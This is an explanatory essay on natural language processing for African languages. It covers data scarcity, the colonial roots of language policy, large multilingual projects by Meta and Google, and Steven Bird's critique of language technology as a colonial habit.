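# Language technology as a colonial project, and community-led natural language processing for African languages

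## African languages, language technology and the colonial past

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computing that deals with human language, including translation, search, question answering and speech transcription. It serves English and a couple of dozen other languages well. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, about a third of the world's total, and most have few or no such tools. Since about 2019, universities, companies and African researchers have done a good deal of work to close that gap. Some critics see a colonial pattern in this work, in which outsiders define the problem, collect the language as data and keep most of the benefits. African researchers have meanwhile built an alternative in which speakers of the languages do the research. Their best-known group is Masakhane, which works across the continent, mostly online.

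### How the tools learn

Engineers train a modern translation system on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations, rather than writing a dictionary or grammar into it. The program takes an English sentence, predicts the Yorùbá version word by word, and compares its prediction with the human translation. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's millions of internal numbers to make the human version slightly more probable. After enough pairs, the system can translate sentences that were not in the corpus. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) usually learns in much the same way from recordings matched with transcripts. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in large amounts of unpaired text, most of it from the web.

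*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a competitive translation system needs millions of sentence pairs and a competent question-answering system around 100,000 examples. A small corpus contains most words too few times for a system to learn how people use them, and the system also picks up the peculiarities of the available texts. Spelling can add to the difficulty. In Yorùbá, the letters *igba* can mean a calabash, two hundred, time, a garden egg or a rope, depending on the tone, which writers show with accents. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (Adebara and Abdul-Mageed, 2022) reports that removing the accents significantly harmed translation from Yorùbá into English but made almost no difference for Bambara. A method that works for one African language may therefore fail for another, and researchers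 need data in each language to find out.

Developers can partly overcome the shortage by training one model on many languages, mostly on plain text, and then refining it with a smaller amount of labelled data, meaning text that people have translated or annotated for a particular task. Some of what the model learns from English or Spanish carries over to other languages, but how much varies greatly. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 test in which such a model had to match English sentences with their translations. Its error rate was 7.8 per cent for Arabic, 46 per cent for Swahili and 61 per cent for Amharic, which is related to Arabic. They attribute the difference partly to grammatical features that well-resourced languages lack. Models have improved enormously since then, but the method still needs some text in the language, and many African languages have hardly any online.

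### How scarce the data is

The usual starting point for web text is Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria laboratory that is building models for 40 African languages, reports that 0.057 per cent of the archive's pages are in an African language. The archive's labels cover only 28 African languages. Part of the shortage comes from mislabelling. Software labels each page by language, and anyone looking for Hausa text will miss a Hausa page labelled "Arabic". The laboratory helped to build a test of 373,230 lines of web text, each labelled by a speaker of the language. On this test, the biggest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than tools made for identifying languages.

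Better labels recover some text, but not much by industry standards. The Pretoria group pooled the open African collections it could find and got 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, under one per cent of what developers use to train a general-purpose model. Afrikaans and Kiswahili make up about half of that pool, while 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. Barker (2026), in *Africa’s AI challenge*, says that AI leaves 98 per cent of African languages "unsupported", which would mean that about forty have any support.

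Researchers often describe how much data a language has using a scale that Joshi and colleagues drew up in 2020. For each of nearly 2,500 languages, they counted the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the Wikipedia pages, which they used as a proxy for unlabelled text. They then sorted the languages into six classes, with names borrowed from a race.

| Class | Data available in 2020 | Languages | Speakers | African examples |
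|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, left-behinds | virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo |
| 1, scraping-bys | some plain text, almost nothing labelled | 222 | 1.0 billion | Kabyle |
| 2, hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Amharic, Swahili, Zulu |
| 3, rising stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Afrikaans |
| 4, underdogs | as much plain text as the winners, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | |
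| 5, winners | plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | |

No African language except Arabic, which has a large research community of its own, reached the top two classes. Joshi and colleagues called the task of bringing the left-behinds into the digital world "probably impossible". Their scale left out datasets that were in neither catalogue, and African researchers have published many more since.

The number of speakers does not explain where each language ends up. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), a paper by members of Masakhane, compares the size of several Wikipedias in May 2020 with the number of people who speak each language. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

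| Language | Articles | Speakers | Class | Articles per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,087,118 | 1,268,100,000 | Winner | 4,800 |
| Afrikaans | 91,002 | 17,500,000 | Rising star | 5,200 |
| Kiswahili | 59,038 | 98,300,000 | Rising star | 600 |
| Yorùbá | 32,572 | 39,800,000 | Rising star | 820 |
| Shona | 5,505 | 9,000,000 | Scraping-by | 610 |
| Zulu | 2,219 | 27,800,000 | Hopeful | 80 |
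| Igbo | 1,487 | 27,000,000 | Scraping-by | 55 |
| Luo | 0 | 4,200,000 | Left-behind | 0 |
| Fon | 0 | 2,200,000 | Left-behind | 0 |

These figures are historical, and the classes are less firm than they look. Nekoto and colleagues call Kiswahili a rising star, while Joshi and colleagues put it one class lower. Joshi and colleagues also give it 18 million speakers, presumably because they left out the many people who learn it as a second language. Such differences can't explain the gap between Afrikaans and Zulu, since Zulu had 10 million more speakers but about a fortieth as many articles.

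### What colonial rule had to do with it

Afrikaans grew out of the Dutch of settlers at the Cape. It became an official language of South Africa in 1925, and for most of the century the state ran schools, universities and a civil service in it. Zulu had no comparable state support. Differences in income and internet access between the two groups of speakers also favour Afrikaans, and they too have a colonial history, so the Wikipedia figures cannot isolate the effect of language policy.

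Elsewhere the colonial powers governed in their own languages. France and Portugal generally also taught in them from the first year of school. Britain and Belgium tended to allow African languages in the lowest classes and switch to English or French higher up. Either way, a person who wanted a post, a court judgment or a degree needed a European language. Outside South Africa, there were a few older colleges, but Britain founded most of its African university colleges only after the Second World War, including Ibadan in 1948.

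Most governments kept the colonial language arrangement after independence. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed count 17 African countries with an indigenous national language, but 14 of them have a foreign language as their main official language. Nigeria officially recognises three of its 512 languages. They write that teachers in many schools still call African languages "vernaculars" and forbid them, with fines or sometimes beatings as punishment. Pupils who fail examinations in the foreign language, they add, cannot continue past elementary school. As a result, many educated Africans cannot read or write the language they speak at home. They post on social media in English or French, partly because most keyboards lack tone marks, so text that could be used to train models in their home languages is never written. Every African language above class 0 on the scale of Joshi and colleagues is either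 an official, regional or school language or one that people use to communicate across communities. This is partly because governments tend to recognise languages that are already large, but Adebara and Abdul-Mageed point out that some of the excluded languages have millions of native speakers.

Some African languages had a written tradition long before Europeans came, including Amharic in its own script and Hausa in Arabic letters. For many others, missions introduced the first spelling in Latin letters because they needed one to print the Bible. African converts did much of this work, among them Samuel Ajayi Crowther, a Yorùbá who led the translation of the Yorùbá Bible. Protestants and Catholics spelled Igbo differently for decades, until a common alphabet was introduced in 1961. Such differences make a small corpus effectively smaller, because occurrences of the same word are split between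 two spellings. Religious text also remains a large part of the text available in African languages. JW300, for years a standard parallel corpus for these languages, consists of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, and Nekoto and colleagues cite it as an example of how narrow the available translations are. A system trained on it will handle religious vocabulary better than medical vocabulary.

Nekoto and colleagues, citing the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, write that colonial governments also imprisoned authors for writing in their own languages. Ngũgĩ himself was detained in 1977 by the government of independent Kenya, after the staging of a play he had co-written in Gikuyu. The play's politics mattered as well as its language, but his detention still makes it hard to blame the whole problem on colonial rule.

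### Who does the research

The same history reduced the number of people who might have built the tools. Nekoto and colleagues report that, of the 2,695 institutional affiliations authors gave at the five main NLP conferences of 2018, five (under 0.2 per cent) were African. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examined the 71,568 papers in the field's main archive and found very few from most African countries. The countries with the fewest papers tended to have the most languages.

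In a newer count, *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) recorded where the 50 most prominent authors in each of 15 topics worked. Only two of the 750 were at African institutions, one under "bias" and one under "speech recognition"; machine translation had none. The exercise was small and relied on a search engine's ranking. It also counts only prominent authors, whereas the 2018 figure covers everyone with a paper at that year's main conferences, so the two numbers do not make a trend. Both counts go by employer, so a Ghanaian at a German university counts as European.

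Research on African languages has grown fast, and much of it happens abroad. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) collected some 2,200 papers from 2005 to 2025, by about 4,900 authors. They found a sharp rise after 2019, which they attribute to grassroots groups such as Masakhane and to new models that can do more with little data. Most of the institutions that contributed the most papers are outside Africa, and the leading ones within it are the South African universities of Pretoria and Stellenbosch. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) puts the continent's share of all AI research worldwide below five per cent, and adds that African researchers are much more likely to write papers with colleagues in Europe or Asia, where the funding comes from, than with those in neighbouring countries.

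Distance and money keep people away from the field's conferences. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, had never held a conference in an African country until its European chapter met in Morocco in 2026. Baez Santamaría, Claus and colleagues, who ran the travel grants, describe them in *Reflections on the EACL 2026 D&I Grants* (2026). They received about 240 applications from around the world and ended with 26 grantees. Most who declined an offer did so because it did not cover the cost of coming. The organisers also report the highest number of African participants of any of the society's chapters. In a note, they explain that they write "underserved" languages instead of the more common "low-resource" because they want to get away from seeing language as "mere data to be extracted".

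### Three words in dispute

That footnote is part of a larger dispute involving three related terms: colonialism, coloniality and decolonisation. Colonialism is the rule of one country over another people and their land, chiefly for the ruler's benefit. In most of Africa it legally ended between the 1950s and 1990. Coloniality, a term that the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano popularised, is the ranking of peoples, languages and kinds of knowledge that colonial governments set up and that schools, markets and universities may continue after colonial rule ends. A Kenyan school that fines a child for speaking Luo is an example, even though the headteacher and the ministry are Kenyan. Decolonisation first meant the withdrawal of the colonial powers. Many writers now also use it for the slower work of undoing what those powers left behind, for instance by teaching in African languages or changing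 who decides what researchers study.

People disagree about how far terms such as "colonial" apply to language technology. An American company can train a model on Hausa text without governing Kano, and most people who call such work colonial mean that it reproduces coloniality, or that taking data resembles the earlier taking of land and labour closely enough to deserve the name. Others accept the history but doubt that it describes what a translation system does to its users.

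## The case for bringing language technology to every language

People who build tools for small languages usually justify the work by what speakers lose without them. They argue that clinics, schools, banks and government offices are moving their services into software, most of which works in only a few dozen languages. Anyone who speaks none of those languages well loses access to health advice, lessons and public services. Engineers can now extend the software to many more languages at a fairly low cost for each, they say, and should do so quickly because people tend to give up a language they can't use on a phone.

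UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gave the argument its most official hearing in December 2019, when it hosted Language Technologies for All, a three-day conference for up to 400 invited guests, at its Paris headquarters. It organised the conference with the European Language Resources Association and the government of Khanty-Mansi, a region of Russia. The concept note (LT4All, 2019) treats access to language technology as a human rights issue, since people need content in a language they know before they can exercise their right to information. The organisers write that all language users "should have access and be able to use Language Technologies", and that languages without such tools are in danger of "digital extinction, if not complete extinction".

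The organisers were even blunter in their invitation. They wrote that everyone should be able to get the technologies in their native language, and that languages that "miss the opportunity" would be "less and less used", while those with machine translation would be used more and more. Bird (2020) quotes the invitation at length in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, a critique of this outlook by a researcher in northern Australia.

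That is two arguments, one about access to services and one about language survival, and they apply to different languages. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers and is in no danger of disappearing, but a Hausa speaker who knows no English still can't use an English app. Often, nearly all speakers of a very small language also know a bigger one and use software in that, and the worry is whether their children will go on speaking the small one. The organisers stated their prediction about survival as a fact, although schooling, work and what parents speak at home surely matter at least as much as software. For most of the large African languages, the case has to rest on access to services.

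### Who is shut out

African researchers were also making the argument about services. In *AI4D*, Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues (2021) describe a programme that gave African teams small grants to build datasets in languages such as Ewe, Wolof and Chichewa. They write that language software is changing health care, finance and education while speakers of African languages are left out. With better tools, governments could reach citizens who know little or no French or English, and companies could understand their customers. They also cite a UNESCO institute's finding of better results in African schools that teach in several languages than in those that teach in one, and they argue that such schools need software in those languages. Some of the authors were members of Masakhane. Two others worked at UNESCO, and a couple of the paper's sentences come almost unchanged from the Paris concept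 note.

The market had not solved the problem because companies looking for a return have little reason to add more languages. Speakers of the top 100 languages in NLP produce 96 per cent of the world's economic output but make up less than 60 per cent of its people. Siminyu and colleagues concluded that African researchers would have to do the work themselves. A person can therefore accept the argument for access without wanting an American company to provide it.

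In 2022 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp, released No Language Left Behind, a translation system for 202 languages. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) point out that nearly 64 per cent of websites were in English, though only 26 per cent of internet users spoke it. They also interviewed 44 native speakers of low-resource languages, 12 of which are spoken mainly in Africa. A Tigrinya speaker told them that fewer than one in five people in Ethiopia had internet access, that poor translation limited what even those people could use, and that language could keep people out of education and jobs. Another interviewee said that during the Covid pandemic, older people in places without trustworthy institutions depended on younger relatives for translated health advice. An Igbo speaker hoped that better translation would lead more people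 to write in Igbo, for instance on Wikipedia.

Most of the 44 interviewees lived in the United States or Europe, 17 worked in technology, and many spoke fluent English. People who had overcome the language barrier were describing it on behalf of those who had not. The Meta team acknowledge this but reply that emigrants keep close ties with home and have heard more criticism of technology than their relatives. That is reasonable, but interviewing emigrants does not replace interviewing people who still face the barrier, such as farmers in Tigray.

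Some African governments now share this view. Barker reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations so that developers can build AI models for the country's languages.

### How a model carries over what it has learned

The hope of covering every language rests on cross-lingual transfer. When a single model is trained on many languages at once, some of what it learns from languages with a lot of data carries over to those with little.

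Suppose a translation model is trained on 100 million French–English sentence pairs and 50,000 Luganda–English pairs. A program first cuts all the text into short pieces, using one list of pieces for every language. Related languages share many of these pieces. For example, *abantu* means "people" in Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Zulu and Xhosa, so it appears in the training text for all four. The first half of the model, the encoder, turns the pieces of a sentence into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The second half, the decoder, produces the translation from those numbers.

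All the languages share the same encoder and decoder. During training, the model may have to translate both a French sentence and a Luganda sentence as "The children are at school", and learning to do this tends to make the encoder produce similar numbers for both. The decoder can then use everything it learned about English from the French pairs when it translates Luganda, so the 50,000 Luganda pairs only have to teach the model how to get from Luganda to those numbers.

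*Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* version of the Meta study, reports signs of this inside the model. Some of the model's layers contain a set of alternative components, called experts, and a switch that sends each piece of text to two of them. Late in the encoder, the switch sent text to much the same experts whatever the language, which suggests that the model was by then handling meaning in a fairly language-neutral way. Late in the decoder, it sent different language families to different experts, and languages in the Benue-Congo group, which includes Yorùbá, Igbo, Kiswahili and Zulu, went to similar ones.

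When unrelated languages share the same internal numbers, an adjustment that improves Hindi may make Hausa worse. The experts were there to limit this problem. The model also tended to memorise small corpora, so Meta's engineers held back the affected language pairs until late in training.

Transfer also helps researchers find more data. Once sentences with the same meaning have similar numbers, a program can compare millions of Luganda sentences from the web with millions of English ones and keep the closest matches as probable translations. The Meta team collected 1.1 billion new sentence pairs in 148 languages this way. They made more by back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary text from the small language into English and the model then learns to translate in the opposite direction. For translation into English from languages with fewer than 100,000 examples, the two methods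 together raised the model's score by 12.5 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation.

Those gains were for translation *into* English, which is the easier direction. To read Luganda, the model only has to convert it to the shared numbers. To write it, the model has to get the spelling, word order and endings right, which it can learn only from Luganda or a closely related language. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present Meta's successor system, which covers more than 1,600 languages, in *Omnilingual MT*. They estimate that it raises the number of languages a model can understand sufficiently well from about 200 to over 400. It performs better than trivially when translating from all 1,600 and into about 1,200. They found that earlier models could often interpret a small language but produced nothing resembling it when asked to write it.

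Machine translation already works better from Luganda into English than from English into Luganda, which complicates the access argument. A Luganda speaker who wants to read an English page about malaria needs translation into Luganda. Translation into English helps outsiders read what Luganda speakers post online.

Speech recognition also relies on transfer. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta system for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no speech recogniser had covered before. They first trained the model on general patterns of speech, using 4.3 million hours of recordings without transcripts. They hid short stretches and trained it to pick the missing sound from about a hundred candidates. They then trained it on recordings with transcripts. To test how far transfer alone would go, they built one version without the recordings they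 had newly collected, about ten hours per language. This version had a character error rate of 47 per cent in languages it had not been trained on. Adding the new recordings lowered the rate to 23 per cent. Transfer gets a model a good part of the way, but here a small amount of data in each language roughly halved the error rate.

Another version can attempt to transcribe a language that was not in its training data. A speaker supplies a few recordings with their transcripts, and the model uses them as examples when it transcribes the next recording. Keren and colleagues concede that the results are not as good as those from full training, but the model doesn't need to be retrained.

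All this makes large, central projects attractive. A team that works only on Luganda can't benefit from the French data unless somebody has trained a model on both, which takes a lot of computing. Costa-jussà and colleagues reported in 2022 that No Language Left Behind took about 650,000 hours of processor time, or 74 years on a single chip. Training the final model used only 8 per cent of that, and the experiments that led up to it used nearly two thirds. Few universities could afford this. Once a company has paid to train such a model and released it, adapting it to one language takes far less computing. Keren and colleagues adapted their smallest speech model to single languages in an hour each, on 32 processors. After training on six and a half hours of Nigerian Fulfulde speech, it made far fewer errors in that language than their largest general model.

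In Meta's own tests, a smaller model sometimes translated better than the large one. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the large model with a much smaller one that handled only English, French and seven varieties of Arabic, including Egyptian and Tunisian. The large model did better in every test of translating out of Arabic, but the small one did better in 11 of the 14 tests of translating into it.

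### Three programmes and their partners

Google has concentrated on data. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of speech in 27 African languages, which together have more than 100 million speakers. Five African organisations gathered the data between 2021 and 2024. The table compares the collection with Meta's two best-known programmes.

| Programme | Languages | Main sources of data | Partners |
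|---|---|---|---|
| No Language Left Behind (Meta, 2022) | 202 | sentence pairs from the web, existing corpora, small sets by professional translators | translation agencies, Wikimedia Foundation |
| Omnilingual ASR (Meta, 2025) | more than 1,600 | public, licensed and internal recordings, plus 3,350 hours commissioned in 348 languages | African Next Voices, Lanfrica/NaijaVoices, Mozilla's Common Voice |
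| WAXAL (Google, 2026) | 27, all African | 14,100 hours of people describing pictures, 2,340 of them transcribed, and 247 hours of studio recordings | Makerere University, University of Ghana, Digital Umuganda, Media Trust, Loud and Clear |

African institutions play a much bigger part in the two later programmes. African Next Voices, also funded by the Gates Foundation, is a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. It supplied 7,200 hours in 13 languages. Lanfrica/NaijaVoices added 110 hours in 11 more, including Igala, Urhobo and Serer. Meta commissioned its own recordings through local organisations, which found and paid native speakers, ideally ten per language for an hour each. The speakers answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Digressions were welcome, and some speakers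 did go off topic.

Work on this scale can contain basic errors. Meta had speakers hired by a second contractor check samples in 206 of the languages, and the speakers found recordings or transcripts under the wrong language code in 20 of those languages. Arabic and Fula, which both have many varieties, were especially troublesome.

WAXAL covers far fewer languages in more depth, with 30 to 220 hours of transcribed speech in most of them. Diack and colleagues write that the African partners led the collection and "retained full ownership" of the data, which Google has published under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse it. They also report that existing speech models made far fewer errors after engineers refined them on this data. Covering 27 fairly large languages makes sense if the aim is to reach as many people as possible, though Meta's coverage of 1,600 makes more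 sense if every language counts equally.

### Leaving a language out

Meta's researchers answer the colonial charge directly. Keren and colleagues cite a later paper by Bird on the risk that outside institutions take language data and return little of value, and they note that some researchers avoid small languages for fear of doing harm. But they argue that leaving these languages alone also harms people. "Not building ASR for long-tail languages is itself a decision", they write, referring to the thousands of languages with little data. Recorded folktales and speeches stay unsearchable, and speakers can't dictate a message or get subtitles, because of a decision someone else made for them. Keren's co-authors include Ife Adebara, who wrote *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* with Abdul-Mageed, so this is not only a company's view.

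The reply is strong because building a tool lets speakers choose whether to use it. In Nigeria, health workers are already using Meta's system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics.

But ignoring a tool doesn't stop other people from using it. Keren and colleagues say their own tool could be used for surveillance and unwanted moderation. Costa-jussà and colleagues warned in 2022 that translation could make a group easier to monitor, censor or defraud, and that people with more education and better connections would benefit most. They also expected some communities to resist letting companies with few ties to them "capitalize on their languages".

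The reply also doesn't settle who should decide whether a language is included. It is an argument against leaving small languages alone, but few of the critics want that. If leaving Urhobo out is a decision made on behalf of its speakers, so is including it without asking them. To address this, Meta pays local partners and lets speakers add a language themselves with a few examples. Keren and colleagues admit that payment doesn't solve everything, since some people may feel financial pressure to take part.

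### The same tools for everyone

The access argument also assumes that speakers of every language need much the same tools. The organisers of LT4All list keyboards, spelling checkers, speech recognition, translation, dialogue systems and summaries, among others. English has all of these, and the organisers treat their absence elsewhere as the problem to solve. Bird describes this view as holding that the major Western languages are the "standard-bearers" and Indigenous languages "need the standard technologies".

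The assumption affects how engineers choose languages. Meta's speech programme included only languages with an established writing system, because a transcript needs a spelling. Speakers of an unwritten language would have to start writing it before they could have the standard tool, even if they had no other use for writing it. Many Africans also use one language at home and another, such as Kiswahili, at the bank or the clinic. For those who use Kiswahili this way, a good Kiswahili service would provide most of the access the argument promises, and a version in their home language might add little.

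Someone who favours access could drop the assumption and keep much of the case. They would only need to show that some speakers of a language want a particular tool and can't manage in another language. That is easy to believe of Hausa, but harder to show for smaller languages with more bilingual speakers. Defending the goal of covering every language would mean showing this need for each of some 2,000 languages in Africa alone, but the organisers of the Paris conference took it for granted.

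## Steven Bird's argument that language technology repeats colonial habits

Lorna Williams, an educator from the Lil'wat First Nation in British Columbia, spoke on 6 December 2019, the last day of the UNESCO conference. She told about 300 listeners that most guidelines and university courses for teaching languages like hers followed the pattern of a colonising language. She said her people had to work out how to speak, teach and maintain their languages "from our ways, from our perspective, from our point of view".

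Bird opens *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* with that passage. He points out that Williams had just sat through two days of enthusiasm for technology and still did not urge her community to catch up with it. He also cites Callum Clayton-Dixon, a 23-year-old Anaiwan man who spoke in 2017 at an Australian government meeting on digital help for Indigenous languages. Many in the room applauded when Clayton-Dixon said that people revive a language by reconnecting with each other and with their country, and that an app can't do it for them.

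Williams was friendlier to technology than the quotation suggests. The Wellness Almanac's *Dr Lorna Wanosts’a7 Williams delivers the keynote speech in Paris* (2019) transcribes much of her speech, in which she also recalled first hearing her people's old stories and songs on wax cylinders: "It felt like we were sitting with our ancestors." In the 1970s she had helped to create a writing system for her language. When a man in Hawaii altered the type ball of an electric typewriter to print it, she and her colleagues typed for days. She ended by asking the people who build technology to "work with us". Her conference paper, *Wa7 szum’in’stum’ ti nqweleutenlhkalha Technology Help and Hindrance in Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Williams, 2019), describes "a new colonial era" whose colonisers are spreading their own idea of how people should connect. But she also thinks technology could be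 the best way to reach the many Indigenous people who live far from home, if it were compatible with their languages and didn't go out of date so fast. She and Bird agree about who should be in charge, though she seems to expect more of the tools.

Bird had spent much of his career building such tools. *Steven Bird*, a short biography from Aikuma, records that he set up the field's main archive of papers and the Natural Language Toolkit, software that many students learn on, and that he is a past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics. He also worked on digital preservation and on a phone app for recording endangered languages. Bird now writes that in those projects he was "prioritising data capture over local self-determination". He went to Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, planning to collect even more data. While helping at a school, a ranger programme and an arts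 centre there, he came to think that treating people's language as data was driving them away from the work.

Bird argues that Indigenous languages declined because of oppression. Colonial governments attacked them deliberately, because a language ties people to their land and identity. Language technologists nevertheless treat the problem as a shortage of recordings. They collect speech as raw material and overlook the people who know the language. They promise that the resulting tools will help the languages survive, but have hardly tested whether they do. Bird concludes that outsiders should begin with what speakers want, because Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination under a United Nations declaration.

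A reader could accept Bird's history but doubt his conclusion, because a tool might help reverse a language's decline whatever caused it, as the altered typewriter helped Williams's colleagues produce schoolbooks. Bird agrees that technologists bring useful tools, but he fears they will repeat the original harm by treating knowledge as a commodity and ignoring the people who have authority over it. Whether they do depends on how they run a project, and much of his paper describes habits that make this harm likely.

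### Kew Gardens and the logic of lack

Bird took part of his vocabulary from Dourish and Mainwaring's *Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse* (2012), a critique of research on ubiquitous computing, which aims to build computers into everyday objects and places. They treat colonialism as, among other things, a way of organising knowledge, and their main example is the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew, in London. In 1876 Kew sponsored the smuggling of rubber seeds out of Brazil, and its botanists then worked out how to grow and tap the trees in Britain's Asian colonies. By Dourish and Mainwaring's figures, Latin America produced 98 per cent of the world's rubber at the start of the twentieth century, but Southeast Asia produced 99 per cent by 1919. Kew could do this because it gathered plants and botanical knowledge from across the empire and fitted them into a single scheme.

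Dourish and Mainwaring find the same five ideas in colonial science and in computing research: knowledge sits in a few centres and should flow out from them; those who have it should bring about progress on behalf of those who don't; a scheme that works in one place will work anywhere; numbers are the way to compare and judge; and life everywhere else will become what life at the centre is today. Researchers who hold these ideas follow what Dourish and Mainwaring call a "logic of lack". They describe a place by what it lacks compared with their laboratory, assume its people want the missing thing, and try to supply it. Dourish and Mainwaring suggest giving up the word "user" because it defines people by their relation to a product they may never have asked for.

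Bird cites them when he calls the archive a legacy of colonial rule and when he lists universal access to knowledge among the colonising ideas. He also recommends their advice on method, and his closing remarks about a "colonial impulse" echo their title.

Under their definition, engineers in California who design gadgets for Californian homes could count as colonial, which is a very broad use of the word. Bird's use of it is better supported, because Australian governments punished children for speaking Aboriginal languages, and he acknowledges that he is a researcher of settler descent who studies those languages. His complaint is chiefly about who has authority over a language. The charge of data colonialism, that outsiders profit from what they take, overlaps with this complaint but needs different evidence.

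### Learning a language from sound alone

In what engineers call the "zero resource scenario", a machine gets only recordings of a language and has to find the sounds and words by itself. A series of contests has promoted this work since 2015. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (2021) required entrants to train their systems only on raw audio. In the organisers' example system, one program learns to predict how a recording continues, and in the process turns each fraction of a second into a list of numbers. A second program sorts those lists into groups of similar sounds and labels each group. Speech thus becomes a string of labels, and a language model learns to predict the next one. The organisers evaluate the result with tests borrowed from psychology, such as whether the system assigns a higher probability to a real word than to a made-up one.

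Bird tells of a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations, but had no use for the linguist's transcripts, dictionary or list of sounds and saw no need to talk to speakers. Bird argues that anyone who works this way is pretending that nobody knows anything about the language. After centuries of colonisation, missions and fieldwork, there is always a wordlist, linguists know which family the language belongs to, and there may well be speakers to ask. An adult learner would use all of that, and only a baby has to start from sound. The method shuts out the people a community regards as authorities on its language, because it makes their knowledge unnecessary.

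Many of these researchers, though, mainly want to understand how infants learn language. Children learn to talk long before they can read, and a machine that did the same might show how this is possible. *Unsupervised neural and Bayesian models for zero-resource speech processing* (2017) gives this as one reason for the research. Most of the test recordings in the contests are in large languages such as English, for which the organisers withhold the transcripts, and this doesn't take any authority over English away from its speakers.

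That is a good answer, but an incomplete one. The organisers have also used Xitsonga and Wolof, which both have dictionaries and millions of speakers, and in 2021 they said that success would open language technology to most of the world's languages. *Exploiting Cross-Lingual Knowledge in Unsupervised Acoustic Modeling for Low-Resource Languages* (2020) moves from infants to endangered languages within a few sentences, and suggests that automatically discovered sounds would make it possible to document those languages systematically. Bird's objection holds against promises of this kind, because a fieldworker who is with a speaker can ask the speaker directly. It does not rule out a narrower use, on old or difficult recordings that nobody is available to transcribe. The research has continued, and *DiscoPhon* (2026) is a new benchmark for one of the tasks that Bird singled out, discovering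 a language's inventory of distinctive sounds without supervision.

### Clean recordings and exact transcripts

Engineers call data "gold" when people have labelled it with the right answers, which are used to train or test a system. For speech recognition, the ideal is a recording of one person talking in a quiet place, with a transcript of every word. Bird argues that such recordings leave out most of what makes speech a human activity, and that engineers judge what remains by two numbers, the size of the dataset and the error rate.

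They also treat the transcript as a neutral record, although the transcriber has to decide where words begin and end, how to spell local pronunciations, and whether to include false starts. Transcribing is dull, and speakers and linguists do most of it. Speakers are then uncomfortable seeing their slips preserved permanently, and many would rather produce a polished version that reflects well on them. Collectors have become a little less strict about what they record since Bird wrote. Meta's recent speech recordings, for instance, include digressions.

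Defenders of collecting can point to old songs recorded on wax cylinders. Williams describes people who believed they had no songs left from their ancestors, until they found some on cylinders in distant places and brought them home. The collectors had hardly been working for these descendants, but the descendants were glad to have the recordings. A community that turns down a recording project today also makes that decision for its grandchildren.

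Bird objects to putting collection before everything else and to leaving outsiders in control of the results, but he doesn't oppose recording itself. He recommends returning what archives already have to the communities, through the phones many people already use to share photographs and songs. The case of the cylinders partly supports his argument, since families had to travel far to find them. The recordings families value most may also be unsuitable for training. Descendants would most like to hear their grandmother telling a story to relatives who laugh and interrupt, but an engineer might well reject that recording as too noisy. Some speakers have taken on documentation themselves. *Vavanagi* (2026), for example, is a community-run platform for documenting the Hula language in Papua New Guinea.

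### Languages without writing

When engineers call a language "unwritten", Bird says, they have already decided that it needs a spelling system, then text, then the tools that require text. He quotes the anthropologist Robert Moore, who observed that people who write about endangered languages treat writing as what decides whether a language survives. This repeats the logic of lack and ignores speakers who pass on local knowledge orally in one language, read and write in another, and may not feel that anything is missing. Williams mentions Indigenous peoples who refuse to write their languages because writing would change the language and their relationships.

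Her own community chose the opposite, and was delighted with its typewriter. People in the same village can also disagree, which is a problem for anyone who says that the community should decide. Bird acknowledges that "No community speaks with a single voice", and that an outsider who makes friends can end up serving one clan or gatekeeper without realising it. Spelling is an especially sensitive subject, and a cherished project may be shut down after years of work. He regards these as risks to accept, and hopes that technologists won't give up on Indigenous languages because of them.

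That advice is sensible for an individual researcher, but it doesn't resolve disagreements within a community. If half a village wants a spelling checker and the other half wants no writing at all, an engineer can't work out what to build from the village's right to self-determination. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and Bird says little about how an outsider should recognise that person.

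### How a tool is supposed to save a language

All three habits rest on the promise that the work will help languages survive. Bird found that nobody had set out the steps, so he drew two diagrams of what people seemed to have in mind. In the documentation diagram, linguists produce recordings, dictionaries and grammars, others turn these into teaching materials, and language programmes use the materials to revive the language. In the technology diagram, linguists and speakers produce training data, and engineers use it to build technologies that help to revive the language. Bird complains that the scheme gives speakers no say. Children learn a language because adults speak it to them, and a better dictionary or speech recogniser may do nothing to make adults speak it.

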